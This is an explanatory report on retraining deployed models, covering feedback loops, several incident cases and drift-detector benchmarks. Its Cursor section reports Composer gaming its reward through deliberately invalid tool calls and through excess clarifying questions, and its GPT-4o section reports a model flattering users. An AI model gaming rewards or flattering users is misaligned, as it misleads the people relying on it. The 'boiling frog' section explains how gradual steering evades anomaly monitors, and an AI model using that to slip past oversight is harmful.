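Retraining lowered the average forecasting error in every year of a study of district heating, where a central plant supplies heat to many buildings. *Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting* (2026) tested eight forecasting setups on data from 2021 to 2024, both without retraining and with retraining whenever a drift detector raised an alarm. In 2023, the average error was 19.7% of the average load with retraining and 22.9% without it. Retraining all the models took only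 about three minutes.

The gain from retraining did not consistently track either the measured change in the data or the number of alarms, so measured drift was a poor guide to how much retraining would help. Two large pretrained forecasters, TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2, beat the retrained models by roughly three to five percentage points. Their weights never changed, but their input included the recent history of heat use, which suggests that recent input can partly substitute for retraining.

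*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tests a continuously updated monitor that predicts when a robot is about to fail at a task. The monitor keeps refitting the final step of its network, which turns internal signals into a prediction, and leaves the rest fixed. In simulation, it ranked failures better than a frozen monitor on four of five test suites, although the result on the main suite was of borderline statistical significance. Its AUROC was also 0.024 to 0.082 higher than that of a monitor that started again after detecting a change. No single monitor was best on all five suites.

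The researchers also used recordings of a real robot arm, switching the task or the control software without giving the monitor any signal of the change. The updated monitor again ranked failures better than the frozen one, whichever model controlled the arm. It also outperformed a monitor that was reset and completely retrained, although the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance. Refitting one small part of a model may therefore work better than replacing all of it, at least for short-term changes in a robot's task.

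In factories, a model also has to keep handling old conditions, because they never go away. In Feuerriegel's study of 25 product configurations at Bosch, methods designed to limit forgetting beat the alternatives by more than 40% on cost-related indicators. The study compared ways of updating, so it doesn't measure the benefit of updating over keeping a frozen model. It does show how forgetting affects costs in an industrial setting, which benchmark accuracy cannot show.

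Suppose the newest product makes up 20% of a factory's output. An update raises accuracy on that product by ten percentage points but lowers accuracy on everything else by four. Overall accuracy falls by 1.2 points, because the new product adds 2 points (0.2 × 10) and the rest subtracts 3.2 (0.8 × 4). Engineers who test the update only on the new product would see an improvement.

### When a correct prediction changes the data

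In all these comparisons, the world changes independently of the model. A model in use can also change the outcomes it will later learn from. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem when a risk score guides treatment and its replacement learns from the treated patients. The treatment lowers the recorded risk, so the replacement is miscalibrated.

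Consider a group of 1,000 similar patients each year. Without treatment, 20% of them would suffer a serious complication. Treatment halves that risk. The hospital treats patients when their predicted risk is 15% or more, and each year it retrains the model on the previous year's outcomes:

| Year | Predicted risk | Treated? | Patients harmed | Rate in next year's training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
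| 1 | 20% | Yes | 100 | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | No | 200 | 20% |
| 3 | 20% | Yes | 100 | 10% |
| 4 | 10% | No | 200 | 20% |

The retrained model fits its training data exactly, yet using it in year 2 harms 100 patients whom the old model would have protected. It has learned the risk for treated patients, but the hospital reads its output as the risk for untreated patients.

Training on all the years together doesn't solve the problem. The prediction goes from 20% to 15%, then 13.3%, and afterwards stays close to 15%. The hospital treats the patients in about half of the years, but 15% is not the true risk for either treated or untreated patients.

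A frozen model would do better here, with 100 patients harmed every year. But it would look miscalibrated in an ordinary audit, because it predicts a 20% complication rate and only 10% of patients have complications. An engineer who recalibrated it to match the records would bring back the extra harm. With any model that doctors act on, a gap like this could mean that the model is wrong or that treatment prompted by its predictions prevented complications. The second explanation doesn't apply to the drift that Davis and colleagues found, because they tested their models on past records and the predictions didn't affect anyone's care.

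To stay useful, the model has to predict the risk without treatment. If a trial has shown that treatment halves the risk, the hospital can double the 10% it observes among treated patients to recover the 20%. It can't estimate the treatment's effect from patient records alone when every flagged patient is treated. Withholding treatment from a few randomly chosen patients would make an estimate possible, but often at an unacceptable risk to those patients.

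### When a false alarm becomes true

A wrong prediction can also produce the outcome that seems to confirm it. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) raises the problem that clinicians who act on imperfect predictions change the data for later models. Suppose an intensive-care model wrongly classifies a patient as dying. Doctors move the patient to palliative care, and the patient dies. The record then contains a death that the model appears to have predicted correctly.

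*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), by the same group, simulated this feedback loop with real intensive-care records. The model predicted death within 48 hours. It was trained on each year's records and then tested on the next year's patients. The main experiments assumed the worst case, in which every false alarm is recorded as a death, so they show how a strong feedback loop behaves but don't measure how strong the loop is in hospitals.

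The alarm threshold with the best initial F1 score, a common measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, wrongly flagged 19% of survivors. A stricter threshold that wrongly flagged 9% gave better results over the long run. If 100 of 1,000 patients would have died anyway, false alarms at the 19% rate add 171 deaths to the records, so 63% of the recorded deaths are errors. At the 9% rate, false alarms add 81 deaths, or 45% of the total. In both cases, every flagged patient is recorded as having died, so every alarm appears correct.

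Large networks deteriorated more than logistic regression when false alarms were common, because they could learn the wrong labels in detail. Standard methods that limit overfitting slowed the decline considerably. Keeping old data also helped. If a hospital starts with 10,000 clean records and adds 1,000 a year with 100 false labels among them, 3.3% of its data is wrong after five years. If it keeps only the latest 5,000 records, the share is 10%. In the experiments, updating more often did more damage when the system discarded old records, but made little difference when it kept them.

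Repairing the labels afterwards was difficult. Methods that search for mislabelled examples did worse on these errors than on random ones, and on a set of credit records they did no better than chance. Leaving all flagged patients out of the next round of training was crude but worked best on the hospital data. Independent human judgement also helped. When simulated clinicians corrected half the errors of a model with a 20% false-alarm rate, it deteriorated less than a model with a 10% rate whose errors were all recorded as correct. A stricter threshold removes only borderline errors, whereas the clinicians also corrected confident ones.

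Akhil Vaid and colleagues (2023), in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, simulated the effects of successful treatment as well, using about 130,000 critical-care admissions in New York and Boston. After one round of retraining, models lost 9–39% of their specificity, the share of unaffected patients whom a model correctly leaves unflagged. Using one model could also make another less accurate. A mortality model lost 8–15% of its specificity when the researchers trained it on data from after a kidney-injury model was introduced. Using a model can therefore affect the training data of the next one a hospital buys, even if the hospital never retrains the first.

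These studies used real patients' records but simulated the doctors' responses. Evidence from the housing market is closer to direct observation. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* cites Malik's 2020 analysis of Zillow, a property website that publishes house price estimates. Malik found that the estimates amplified pricing errors, particularly when an overestimate pushed up the price. The inflated price is then a genuine market outcome, so training a model on it reinforces the original error.

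### Predictions that are stable under their own influence

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) introduced the framework that gave the theory of such loops its name. In this framework, deploying a model θ produces a data distribution D(θ), and retraining finds the model with the lowest loss on that distribution. A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data its own deployment produces.

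These are different properties, as *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) explains, because a stable model only has to perform best on the data its own predictions have shaped. The hospital example has no stable prediction, since any prediction of 15% or more leads to treatment and a 10% rate of harm, and any lower one leads to a 20% rate. The optimal prediction under squared error is 15%, because it is the closest to the resulting 10% that still triggers treatment. It is not calibrated, since it is higher than the actual rate. In this case the lowest loss coincides with less harm, but minimizing loss favors predictable outcomes, which need not be good.

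Retraining does converge if the model's influence is weak and smooth enough. The condition, as the survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives it, is

ε < γ/β

Here ε limits how much the data can change when the model's parameters change, γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β limits how much the gradient of the loss can change when the data change. If the condition holds, each round removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to a single stable model. The hospital example violates the condition because moving the prediction from 14.9% to 15.1% halves the risk.

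Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses what happens when the influence is strong. One example is a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video. The platform shows videos with high predictions more prominently, and people then watch them for longer. In a simple version, the next prediction is

f(next) = (s + b·f)/(1 + δ)

The stable signal, s, is the part of the watch time that comes from the video's quality. The coefficient b measures the effect of the platform's own prediction, f. The designers choose δ, a penalty on large predictions.

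Suppose s is 2 minutes, b is 0.8 and there is no penalty. Starting from zero, the first three predictions are 2, 3.6 and 4.9 minutes, and later ones settle at 10. With b at 1.2, the predictions grow without limit, but adding a penalty of δ = 0.5 makes them settle at 6.7 minutes, while people actually watch for 10. Under the same settings, predictions for a second video with half the quality settle at 3.3 minutes, while people actually watch for 5. The predictions rank the two videos correctly but are poorly calibrated, as with many of the hospital models.

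That result holds only if the feedback is equally strong for both videos. If b is 1.4 for the second video, its prediction settles at 10 minutes and that video ranks above the better one. Hardt's analysis gives a reason to expect many retraining loops to settle, but a loop can settle on a bad ranking.

Feedback can distort the mix of answers as well as their size. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) shows that retraining a model on data that includes its past outputs can make it more useful while amplifying its biases. Suppose 60% of photographs of people cooking show women, and a model labels blurred versions of such photographs. If it always chooses the likelier label, it labels all of them as women, and the share of women in the next training set rises above 60%. If it draws labels at random according to calibrated probabilities, the share stays near 60%. In experiments with images and language,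 models that behaved more like they were sampling in this way were generally better calibrated and more stable.

### What observation cannot settle

Data from predictors in use reflect both changes in the world and changes in how people record it. In the German study, researchers identified sepsis and delirium from the diagnosis codes hospital staff entered at discharge, and kidney injury from fixed clinical criteria. Calibration shifted only for sepsis and delirium, and Cabanillas Silva and colleagues suggest changes in coding as a possible cause. They tested whether smaller samples or rarer events could explain the difference, but neither produced a shift in the kidney-injury model. At one hospital, recorded delirium had also risen while staff were making extensive efforts to recognise it, so some of the additional cases were probably ones that staff would not have recorded before.

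Missing outcomes are a separate problem, which is harder to fix when the model's predictions affect which ones are missing. *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes how chip factories physically measure only a sample of their silicon wafers and use models to estimate the rest. If the factory picks the sample without regard to the predictions, the measurements still represent all the wafers. In a hospital, however, doctors treat patients because the model flagged them, so nobody observes what would have happened to those patients without treatment. Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't recover those outcomes. A silent trial, in which doctors never see the model's predictions, avoids this problem but can't show what will happen once doctors do see them.

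Feedback is also hard to distinguish from ordinary drift. In Hardt's model, three successive predictions are enough to calculate the strength of the feedback if nothing else changes. For example, predictions of 0, 2 and 3.6 minutes give b = (3.6 − 2)/(2 − 0) = 0.8. But the same predictions would appear without feedback if the video's appeal had risen from 2 minutes to 3.6. Telling the two apart requires an experiment, such as showing some users videos in an order that ignores the predictions.

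Published cases of truly continuous updating are scarce, partly because many industries avoid it. Vela and colleagues note that healthcare has generally avoided automatic retraining. *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing* (2026) favours periodic retraining from scratch, in part because frequent changes are difficult in a heavily regulated industry. The factory system in *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (2026) checks its models weekly. It retrains them when performance drops, equipment changes or enough new data arrives, and a new model must pass a test on past data before replacing the old one.

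*Look Before You Launch* (2026) describes a faster loop at a company that trains many machine-learning models. A predictor called LEAP estimates how fast each training job will run on different hardware. Every night it retrains on the last 30 days of data, about 750,000 job attempts, including the measured speeds of jobs it placed itself. Because the speeds are measured, predicting a speed doesn't make it true. But the log records only how each job ran on the hardware it received. If LEAP wrongly rated one kind of chip as slow, it could send few jobs there and collect little data that would correct the mistake, much like the simulated bacterium that never tried running. A test on the most recent day's jobs would also lack data on how those jobs would have run on other hardware.

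The heating and robot studies compare updating methods fairly because every method receives the same recorded data, but this also means that no method can influence what happens next. The hospital simulations include that influence, but they retrain models only at intervals and have to assume how doctors respond. Measuring the effects of continuous updating and this influence together would require running frozen and continuously updated models at the same time on separate groups of people for months, with some decisions made at random.

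## Reports of incidents in deployed systems

Side-by-side trials of that kind are rare. More often, the public learns how an updating system failed after someone notices a problem and the operator explains it. These explanations cover both systems that change throughout the day and those that change only when a company releases a new version.

### Google Flu Trends

From 2008, Google Flu Trends estimated the share of visits to US doctors that were for flu-like illness. It published daily estimates up to two weeks before the official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Copeland, Romano and colleagues explain in *Google Disease Trends* that Google's engineers compared about 50 million search terms with past CDC figures and kept the small set that best matched those figures. The engineers then fitted a straight line to estimate the share of visits for flu-like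 illness from those terms' share of all searches.

Google Flu Trends updated its estimates every day, but Google rarely changed the model that produced them. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) describes a new version from September 2009, which used data from the start of the swine flu pandemic.

Until the winter of 2012–13, the largest error in Google Flu Trends' national estimate was 1.13 percentage points. In the week starting 13 January 2013, Flu Trends estimated that flu-like illness accounted for 10.56% of outpatient visits, while the CDC reported 4.52%. People were searching for flu far more often than the amount of illness would explain, which is a case of concept drift.

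The journal *Nature* reported the problem early that year, about 18 months after it began. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that the estimate had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. In the first week of 2012 it was about 65% too high. Flu was uncommon at the time, so the error was only about one percentage point and attracted little attention.

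Google blamed the errors on news coverage that led healthy people to search for flu. Lazer and colleagues doubt that this was the main cause, because heavy coverage of bird flu in 2005–06 and swine flu in 2009 had not produced similar errors. They suspect changes to the search engine. Google had begun suggesting related searches in June 2011, and in February 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever. The timing fits their explanation, but nobody outside Google could test either one.

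Copeland and colleagues tried other models on the same winter. For the week of 13 January they obtained these estimates:

| Source of the estimate | Flu-like illness as a share of visits |
|---|---|
| CDC | 4.52% |
| Flu Trends as it ran | 10.56% |
| Same method, refitted on data from 2003 to 2012 | 8.21% |
| Elastic net, which weights each search term separately | 5.82% |

Refitting the old model would have removed only about two-fifths of that week's error. The elastic net removed almost four-fifths, although the engineers chose it after seeing what had gone wrong. Google announced that it would use the elastic net the following season and reduce the influence of searches during heavy news coverage. According to Lazer and colleagues, the estimated peak was still about 30% too high.

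A simpler correction was available throughout, because each CDC report showed how wrong a recent estimate had been and the errors tended to persist from week to week. In 2013–14, the average error was 0.211 percentage points for Flu Trends and 0.233 for a forecast based only on older CDC figures and the time of year. A model that combined both sources with Flu Trends' latest known error had an average error of 0.085. Thirty weeks of national data were too few to establish that improvement, but the regional data supported it.

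Stefansen's *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine* (2014) announced Google's next US model, which did take in CDC figures during the season. A year later, Google stopped running the public site and passed the search data to health institutions (Google, *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends*, 2015). *Compressing Search with Language Models* (2024) reports flu estimates from search data alone that match or beat forecasts based on past flu figures.

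### Microsoft's Tay

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay was meant to learn from conversations with the public. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets," according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Tay began posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline about 16 hours after launch.

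The public evidence doesn't establish that Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned abuse from its users, although people often cite it as a model that did. *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) quotes an early company statement that called Tay a machine learning project and connected its responses to learning. Microsoft's later apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), attributes Tay's behavior to a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability. It doesn't identify the vulnerability, or explain what Tay stored or whether anything one user wrote could change the replies to another.

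Some of Tay's offensive posts required no learning, because users could tell it to repeat their words. Others may have come from the current conversation or from the original training data. The incident therefore shows that strangers could quickly steer a public chatbot, but it is weak evidence about updates to a model's weights.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, was a discrete release, not continuous learning. It is relevant because its training used feedback from users of previous versions.

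OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes, including fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited this behaviour.

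A small shift in the weight of each reward can have this effect. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up 10% of the total, the honest reply scores higher overall, at 0.76 to 0.63. If they make up 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.64. The order changes when the weight on ratings passes about 29%.

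Before the release, the offline evaluations generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares two versions on separate groups of users, and the small group who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honest or sound answers, and it released the model because of the users' response.

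The A/B test was a poor check on this failure because OpenAI's A/B tests measure, among other things, the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the new reward used. If users rate flattery highly, training increases flattery and the test records an improvement. The simulated shopping assistants that learned from polite thanks after failed purchases had a similar problem.

OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear, and the company changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that behaviour problems could block a launch even when the numerical results looked good.

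### A coding model that updates every five hours

Cursor's coding agent, Composer, is much closer to continuous learning. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described a cycle that begins with billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version. Software converts the users' reactions into rewards, and training adjusts all the model's weights. The new version must pass a set of tests before it reaches users. The company can repeat this cycle as often as every five hours, so most of the training data comes from the version it is updating.

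In an A/B test with Composer 1.5, the measured changes were:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edits remain in the user's code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Delay | −10.3% |

All three changes are improvements, but Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. The measures also average over all users, so they could hide a decline in performance on an uncommon programming language.

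Gaps in the reward caused two failures in Cursor's Composer model. In one, the training system discarded any example with an invalid call to the tools Composer uses to read files and run commands. Composer learned to avoid the penalty for failure by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. For example, if success earns 1 point and failure loses 1, a task with a 20% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.6. A discarded attempt has no effect on training, which is equivalent to a reward of zero. Cursor's engineers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

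The other failure was harder to recognise because asking clarifying questions is often desirable. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so it could avoid a penalty by asking a question instead of making a risky edit. The reward did not discourage further questions, and the share of replies that contained edits began to fall steeply. The company noticed the trend through its monitoring, and engineers changed the reward to stabilise the share of replies with edits. Jackson and colleagues don't say when either failure happened or how long it lasted.

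A zero reward for doing nothing can also be useful, as it was for Cursor's earlier code-completion model. Jain gives a simplified version of the model's reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects and 0 for showing nothing. A suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and rejected far fewer. This reward suits a code-completion tool because showing nothing is often right, whereas an agent that avoids difficult work fails at its task.

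Jackson and colleagues accept that live training creates more opportunities for such tricks, but they argue that real users also make the tricks harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas a user who needs working code will notice that it is missing, which alerts developers to the problem.

This argument is strongest when users can see the harm and their reaction reaches the people or software that control training. In the first failure, the system discarded the examples that would have counted against the trick. In the second, Jackson and colleagues credit monitoring with the discovery. GPT-4o's users often rewarded the behaviour that OpenAI wanted to prevent. Developers can also find tricks without live users. In May 2026, Cursor reported unexpected reward hacking in the synthetic tasks it used to train Composer 2.5.

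### A verbal habit that spread between releases

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how successive models came to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, a case that became public in April 2026. These models were also separate releases, but outputs from one stage of training could become data for a later one.

The signal was a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality that users could select in ChatGPT. OpenAI compared answers to the same problems and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets it audited, this reward tended to be higher for answers containing creature words. Responses with the Nerdy personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's total but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as other responses.

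The habit spread beyond that personality. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI also found many examples with creature words in GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data, and earlier models may have generated some of them. OpenAI describes a loop in which training rewards a habit, the model repeats it, and training on the resulting text reinforces it.

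Users and a safety researcher had noticed odd wording in November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175%, but the absolute numbers didn't seem alarming. OpenAI found the connection to the Nerdy personality only after GPT-5.4. It retired the personality in mid-March 2026, and also removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding product to suppress these mentions.

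The references to goblins were mostly harmless, and they were easy to count because the word is unusual. A less visible habit, such as a slight preference for one kind of advice, could pass from one version to the next in the same way.

### Slow, deliberate steering

An attacker can exploit updating by changing a system's data so gradually that each step looks normal. In 2009, Benjamin Rubinstein and colleagues studied this threat to software that learns the normal pattern of traffic on a computer network and raises an alarm when traffic departs from it. An attacker who adds a little more traffic each week can shift the learned pattern until a later attack no longer stands out. The researchers called these "boiling frog" attacks.

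The running average from the start of this report shows why the method works. Suppose a monitor's average is 0, its updating rate α is 0.1, and it raises an alarm when a reading is more than 3 above the average. A sudden reading of 20 triggers the alarm. But if each new reading is 2.9 above the current average, no alarm sounds and the average rises by 0.29 each time. After 59 readings the average has passed 17, so a reading of 20 no longer triggers the alarm.

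A steady rise never triggers the alarm if each step is smaller than α times the alarm limit, so faster updating makes the monitor easier to manipulate. With α = 0.5, the attacker needs only 12 readings. The attacker would need about 35,000 against a monitor that had already taken 100 readings and weighted every reading equally, but that monitor would also keep raising alarms long after a legitimate change.

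These figures assume the attacker controls every reading. If the attacker supplies one reading in ten and the others stay near 0, the average settles at only about 0.3. On a network, though, the attacker's traffic adds to the legitimate traffic, so even a small attacker can influence every measurement.

An alarm can miss slow change even when nobody is attacking the system. Google Flu Trends had detectors that removed sudden jumps in searches, because Google knew that surges caused by news usually lasted three to seven days. In 2012–13 the surge lasted all season and the detectors missed it. Google also knew that people could distort its flu estimate. After a newspaper published one of the search terms in 2008, searches for it rose immediately, and Google kept the other terms secret.

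A fixed record of past behaviour can reveal a gradual shift because new data doesn't change the record. But the record alone can't show whether an attack or ordinary growth caused the shift.

### What gets reported, and by whom

Incident reports are a self-selected sample, because somebody has to notice the failure and the operator usually has to decide to explain it. Flattery in ChatGPT affected many people at once and was easy to recognise, but a model that slowly got worse at a rare task might produce only a few scattered complaints. Composer's five-hour cycle allows up to about 1,750 updates a year, so Jackson and colleagues' two examples could be most of its failures or very few.

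Companies also write most of the detailed accounts, because they hold the records. A source that looks independent may only repeat the company's account. For example, the AI Incident Database's *Report 2398* on Tay is a copy of Microsoft's apology. Accounts from the same company can also conflict. Copeland and colleagues report only one update to Flu Trends between its launch and 2013, whereas Stefansen describes annual retraining. Lazer and colleagues found that a Google data file labelled as the 2009 model's results came from the 2008 model. They used an archived copy of the website to establish this, after failing to get an answer from Google.

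Flu Trends was unusually easy to check because the CDC published independent flu figures every week. Most incidents have neither an independent measure nor an unchanged version running alongside the new one, so it is hard to tell whether an update caused the decline. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces the complaints to three changes in the product: a different default level of reasoning, a bug that dropped the model's earlier reasoning, and an instruction to write less. None of these changes involved learning from users, but outsiders could easily have mistaken the decline for model drift.

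## Tests of detection methods, and what operators monitor

Anthropic could trace the decline in Claude Code because it had records of what it had changed. To notice a failure in the first place, an operator has to monitor the right data, and each kind of data reveals only some of the four failures:

| Data monitored | Drift | Forgetting | Overconfidence | Confident misinterpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
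| Inputs | Input shift only | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Predictions and confidence | Changes in the mix of predictions | Visible only if predictions change noticeably | Missed | Shows that a model has settled on an answer, not that the answer is wrong |
| True outcomes | Caught, but late | Caught when old kinds of case return | Caught | Caught if the records include rejected data |
| Retained tests | Model drift, but not changes in the world | Caught for the skills tested | Caught on old material | Caught only if a test presents contrary evidence |
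| Internal representations | Changes inside the network | Possible early sign | Missed | Missed |

### Monitoring inputs

Operators can monitor inputs immediately, without waiting for labels. A two-sample test compares recent inputs with a reference set, such as the training data. One common version, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, measures the largest difference between the two samples in the share of values below any one point. For example, if 40% of a lender's 500 reference applicants were under 35, compared with 55% of its latest 500, the largest difference is at least 15 percentage points. With samples of this size, chance alone produces a difference above about 10.3 points only 1% of the time, so the test raises an alarm.

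With 50,000 applicants in each sample, the limit is only about 1 point. A system that handles many applicants can therefore set off alarms for shifts too small to affect its predictions, unless the operator also sets a minimum size of change.

Testing many features separately produces many false alarms. If an operator tests 50 independent features every day at the 1% level, at least one false alarm occurs on about 40% of days (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), or roughly 144 days a year. A stricter level of 0.02% reduces this to about 1% of days, but the lender's test then needs a difference of 13.6 points instead of 10.3, so it misses more real changes.

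Testing each feature separately can also miss a change in how features combine. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* describes the Discriminative Drift Detector (D3), which instead trains a classifier to tell old inputs from recent ones. If the classifier does much better than guessing, the inputs have changed.

A test that looks only at inputs cannot detect a change in the correct answer to the same input. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* added artificial changes to seven real datasets and compared 14 detectors. One input-only detector had an average rank of 1.0 when the features were abruptly rearranged, but 13.1 when the labels of one class were changed. In simulations in *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026), another input-only detector missed every change in the relation between inputs and outcomes.

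### Monitoring errors

Once true outcomes arrive, an operator can monitor the error rate directly. Gama, Medas and colleagues introduced a widely used way to do this, the Drift Detection Method (DDM), in *Learning with Drift Detection*. It works as follows:

1. After each outcome, DDM calculates the error rate p over all i cases so far and its standard deviation, s = √(p(1 − p)/i).
2. It stores the values of p and s from the point where p + s was lowest, as p_min and s_min.
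3. If p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min, it gives a warning and starts storing new cases.
4. If p + s reaches p_min + 3s_min, it signals drift, and the system trains a new model on the cases since the warning. If the error falls back first, DDM treats the warning as a false alarm.

Suppose p + s is lowest after 1,000 cases, when the error rate p is 10% and s is 0.0095. DDM then gives a warning when p + s reaches about 11.9% and signals drift at about 12.8%. If the true error rate jumps to 30%, p + s typically reaches the warning level after about 50 more cases and the drift level after about 100. If the jump came after 10,000 cases at 10%, it would take about 150 cases to reach the warning level and 300 to reach the drift level, because p averages the new errors with a longer history.

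Unusually few errors at the start can cause a false alarm. A model with a true error rate of 10% has about a 7% chance of making exactly one error in its first 40 cases. That sets the drift level at 9.9%, and p + s will typically pass it within about another 100 cases, even though nothing has changed.

Gama and colleagues tested the method on Australian electricity prices. A decision tree trained on all earlier data had an error of 18.7% on the final day, and the method reduced this to 10.4%. Training on only the last year of data gave 12.5%, which means that much of the improvement came from dropping old data.

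Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, took a different approach with ADWIN, which compares recent errors with older ones. It splits its window of recent results into an older part and a newer part, and tries many possible splits. If the error rates of the two parts differ by more than a threshold, it drops the older part. In the basic version, the threshold is

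ε = √(ln(4n/δ)/(2m)), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

Here n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of older and newer cases, n is their total, and δ controls the risk of false alarms. Suppose a model's error rate is 10% over 1,000 cases and then rises to 25%. With δ at 0.002, the threshold is 21 percentage points after 200 new cases and just under 15 after 500, so ADWIN would typically need about 500 new cases to detect the 15-point rise. Practical versions react sooner because they also account for the variance of the errors.

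Neither method can react before the outcomes arrive. Oda measured the effect of late labels on another detector. The detector found a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes after 1,300 cases when labels were immediate, after 2,300 when they were 1,000 cases late, and after 3,300 when they were 2,000 cases late.

Operators can also use outcomes to detect overconfidence if they store each prediction's confidence. Outcomes reveal forgetting only when the old cases return, so the soup forecaster's errors in July cannot show what it has forgotten about winter. To detect a confident misinterpretation, operators must also include in the error record any readings that a gate discarded.

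### Telling harmless shifts from harmful ones

A model's error rate can rise because more of the inputs are difficult, even if the model has learned the right relation. In Oda's simulations, error-based detectors raised alarms when only the inputs had changed. Retraining after such an alarm used 2,000 labels and improved accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. When the relation itself had changed, retraining raised accuracy on one stream from 60% to 86%.

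Oda's own detector distinguishes a shift in the inputs from a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. It trains two classifiers to tell old cases from new ones, one using only the inputs and the other using the outcomes as well. If the first classifier can separate old from new, the inputs have shifted. If the second separates them more easily, the relation has changed. If old and new inputs barely overlap, the detector reports that it can't determine whether the relation has changed.

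It made no errors in 40 test runs, 30 of which contained a change, but it needed 500 to 1,650 cases to detect a change. The streams were simple simulations, and with only 40 runs, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%.

### Trials of drift detectors on real data

Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?*, used two real datasets for which earlier research had identified a time of change. In the electricity data, trading between Australian regions began on 2 May 1997. In the flight data, the pattern of delays changed at the weekend. These are some of the results:

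| Detector | Electricity, tested weekly | Flight delays, tested daily |
|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | Right week, no false alarms | Right day, but false alarms on half or all of the earlier days |
| DDM | Right week, with false alarms in none or all of the earlier weeks | Missed the change, or found it after false alarms on every earlier day |
| Best input-based detector | Right week, no false alarms | Missed the change |

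The figures are ranges because the results varied with the classifier whose errors the detector monitored. They are also less precise than they look. The flight test covered only two days before the change, so a 50% false-alarm rate means one false alarm. The electricity test covered only about two weeks before the change, far too few to show that ADWIN rarely raises false alarms.

Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) found in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* that changing the classifier can reverse a ranking of drift detectors. On one simulated stream, the detector DDM averaged about 238,000 cases between false alarms with a simple probabilistic classifier, but only about 1,400 with a decision tree. This drop moved DDM from first to last of three detectors on a common combined score. With the probabilistic classifier, DDM missed 70% of the changes, so its score overstated how well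 it performed.

Iovine and colleagues compared ten detectors on 16 real and simulated datasets, using the same simple prediction method throughout. ADWIN found the most changes and was among the fastest, but was prone to false alarms. DDM and Page–Hinkley, which adds up deviations from the average error, raised fewer false alarms but reacted more slowly. All ten ran with default settings, which may have put some at a disadvantage.

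A detector's speed is misleading on its own. In *A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams* (2023), the fastest detector raised so many alarms that the share of correct ones rounded to 0%. On streams with no change, all but three of the detectors raised false alarms.

*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* tested detectors after tuning each one on other datasets. SEED and STEPD, which compare recent errors with older ones, performed most consistently. But the benchmark shuffled the data before adding changes, which removed seasonal patterns and trends, and it supplied every outcome immediately. In both benchmarks, gradual changes were harder to detect than sudden ones.

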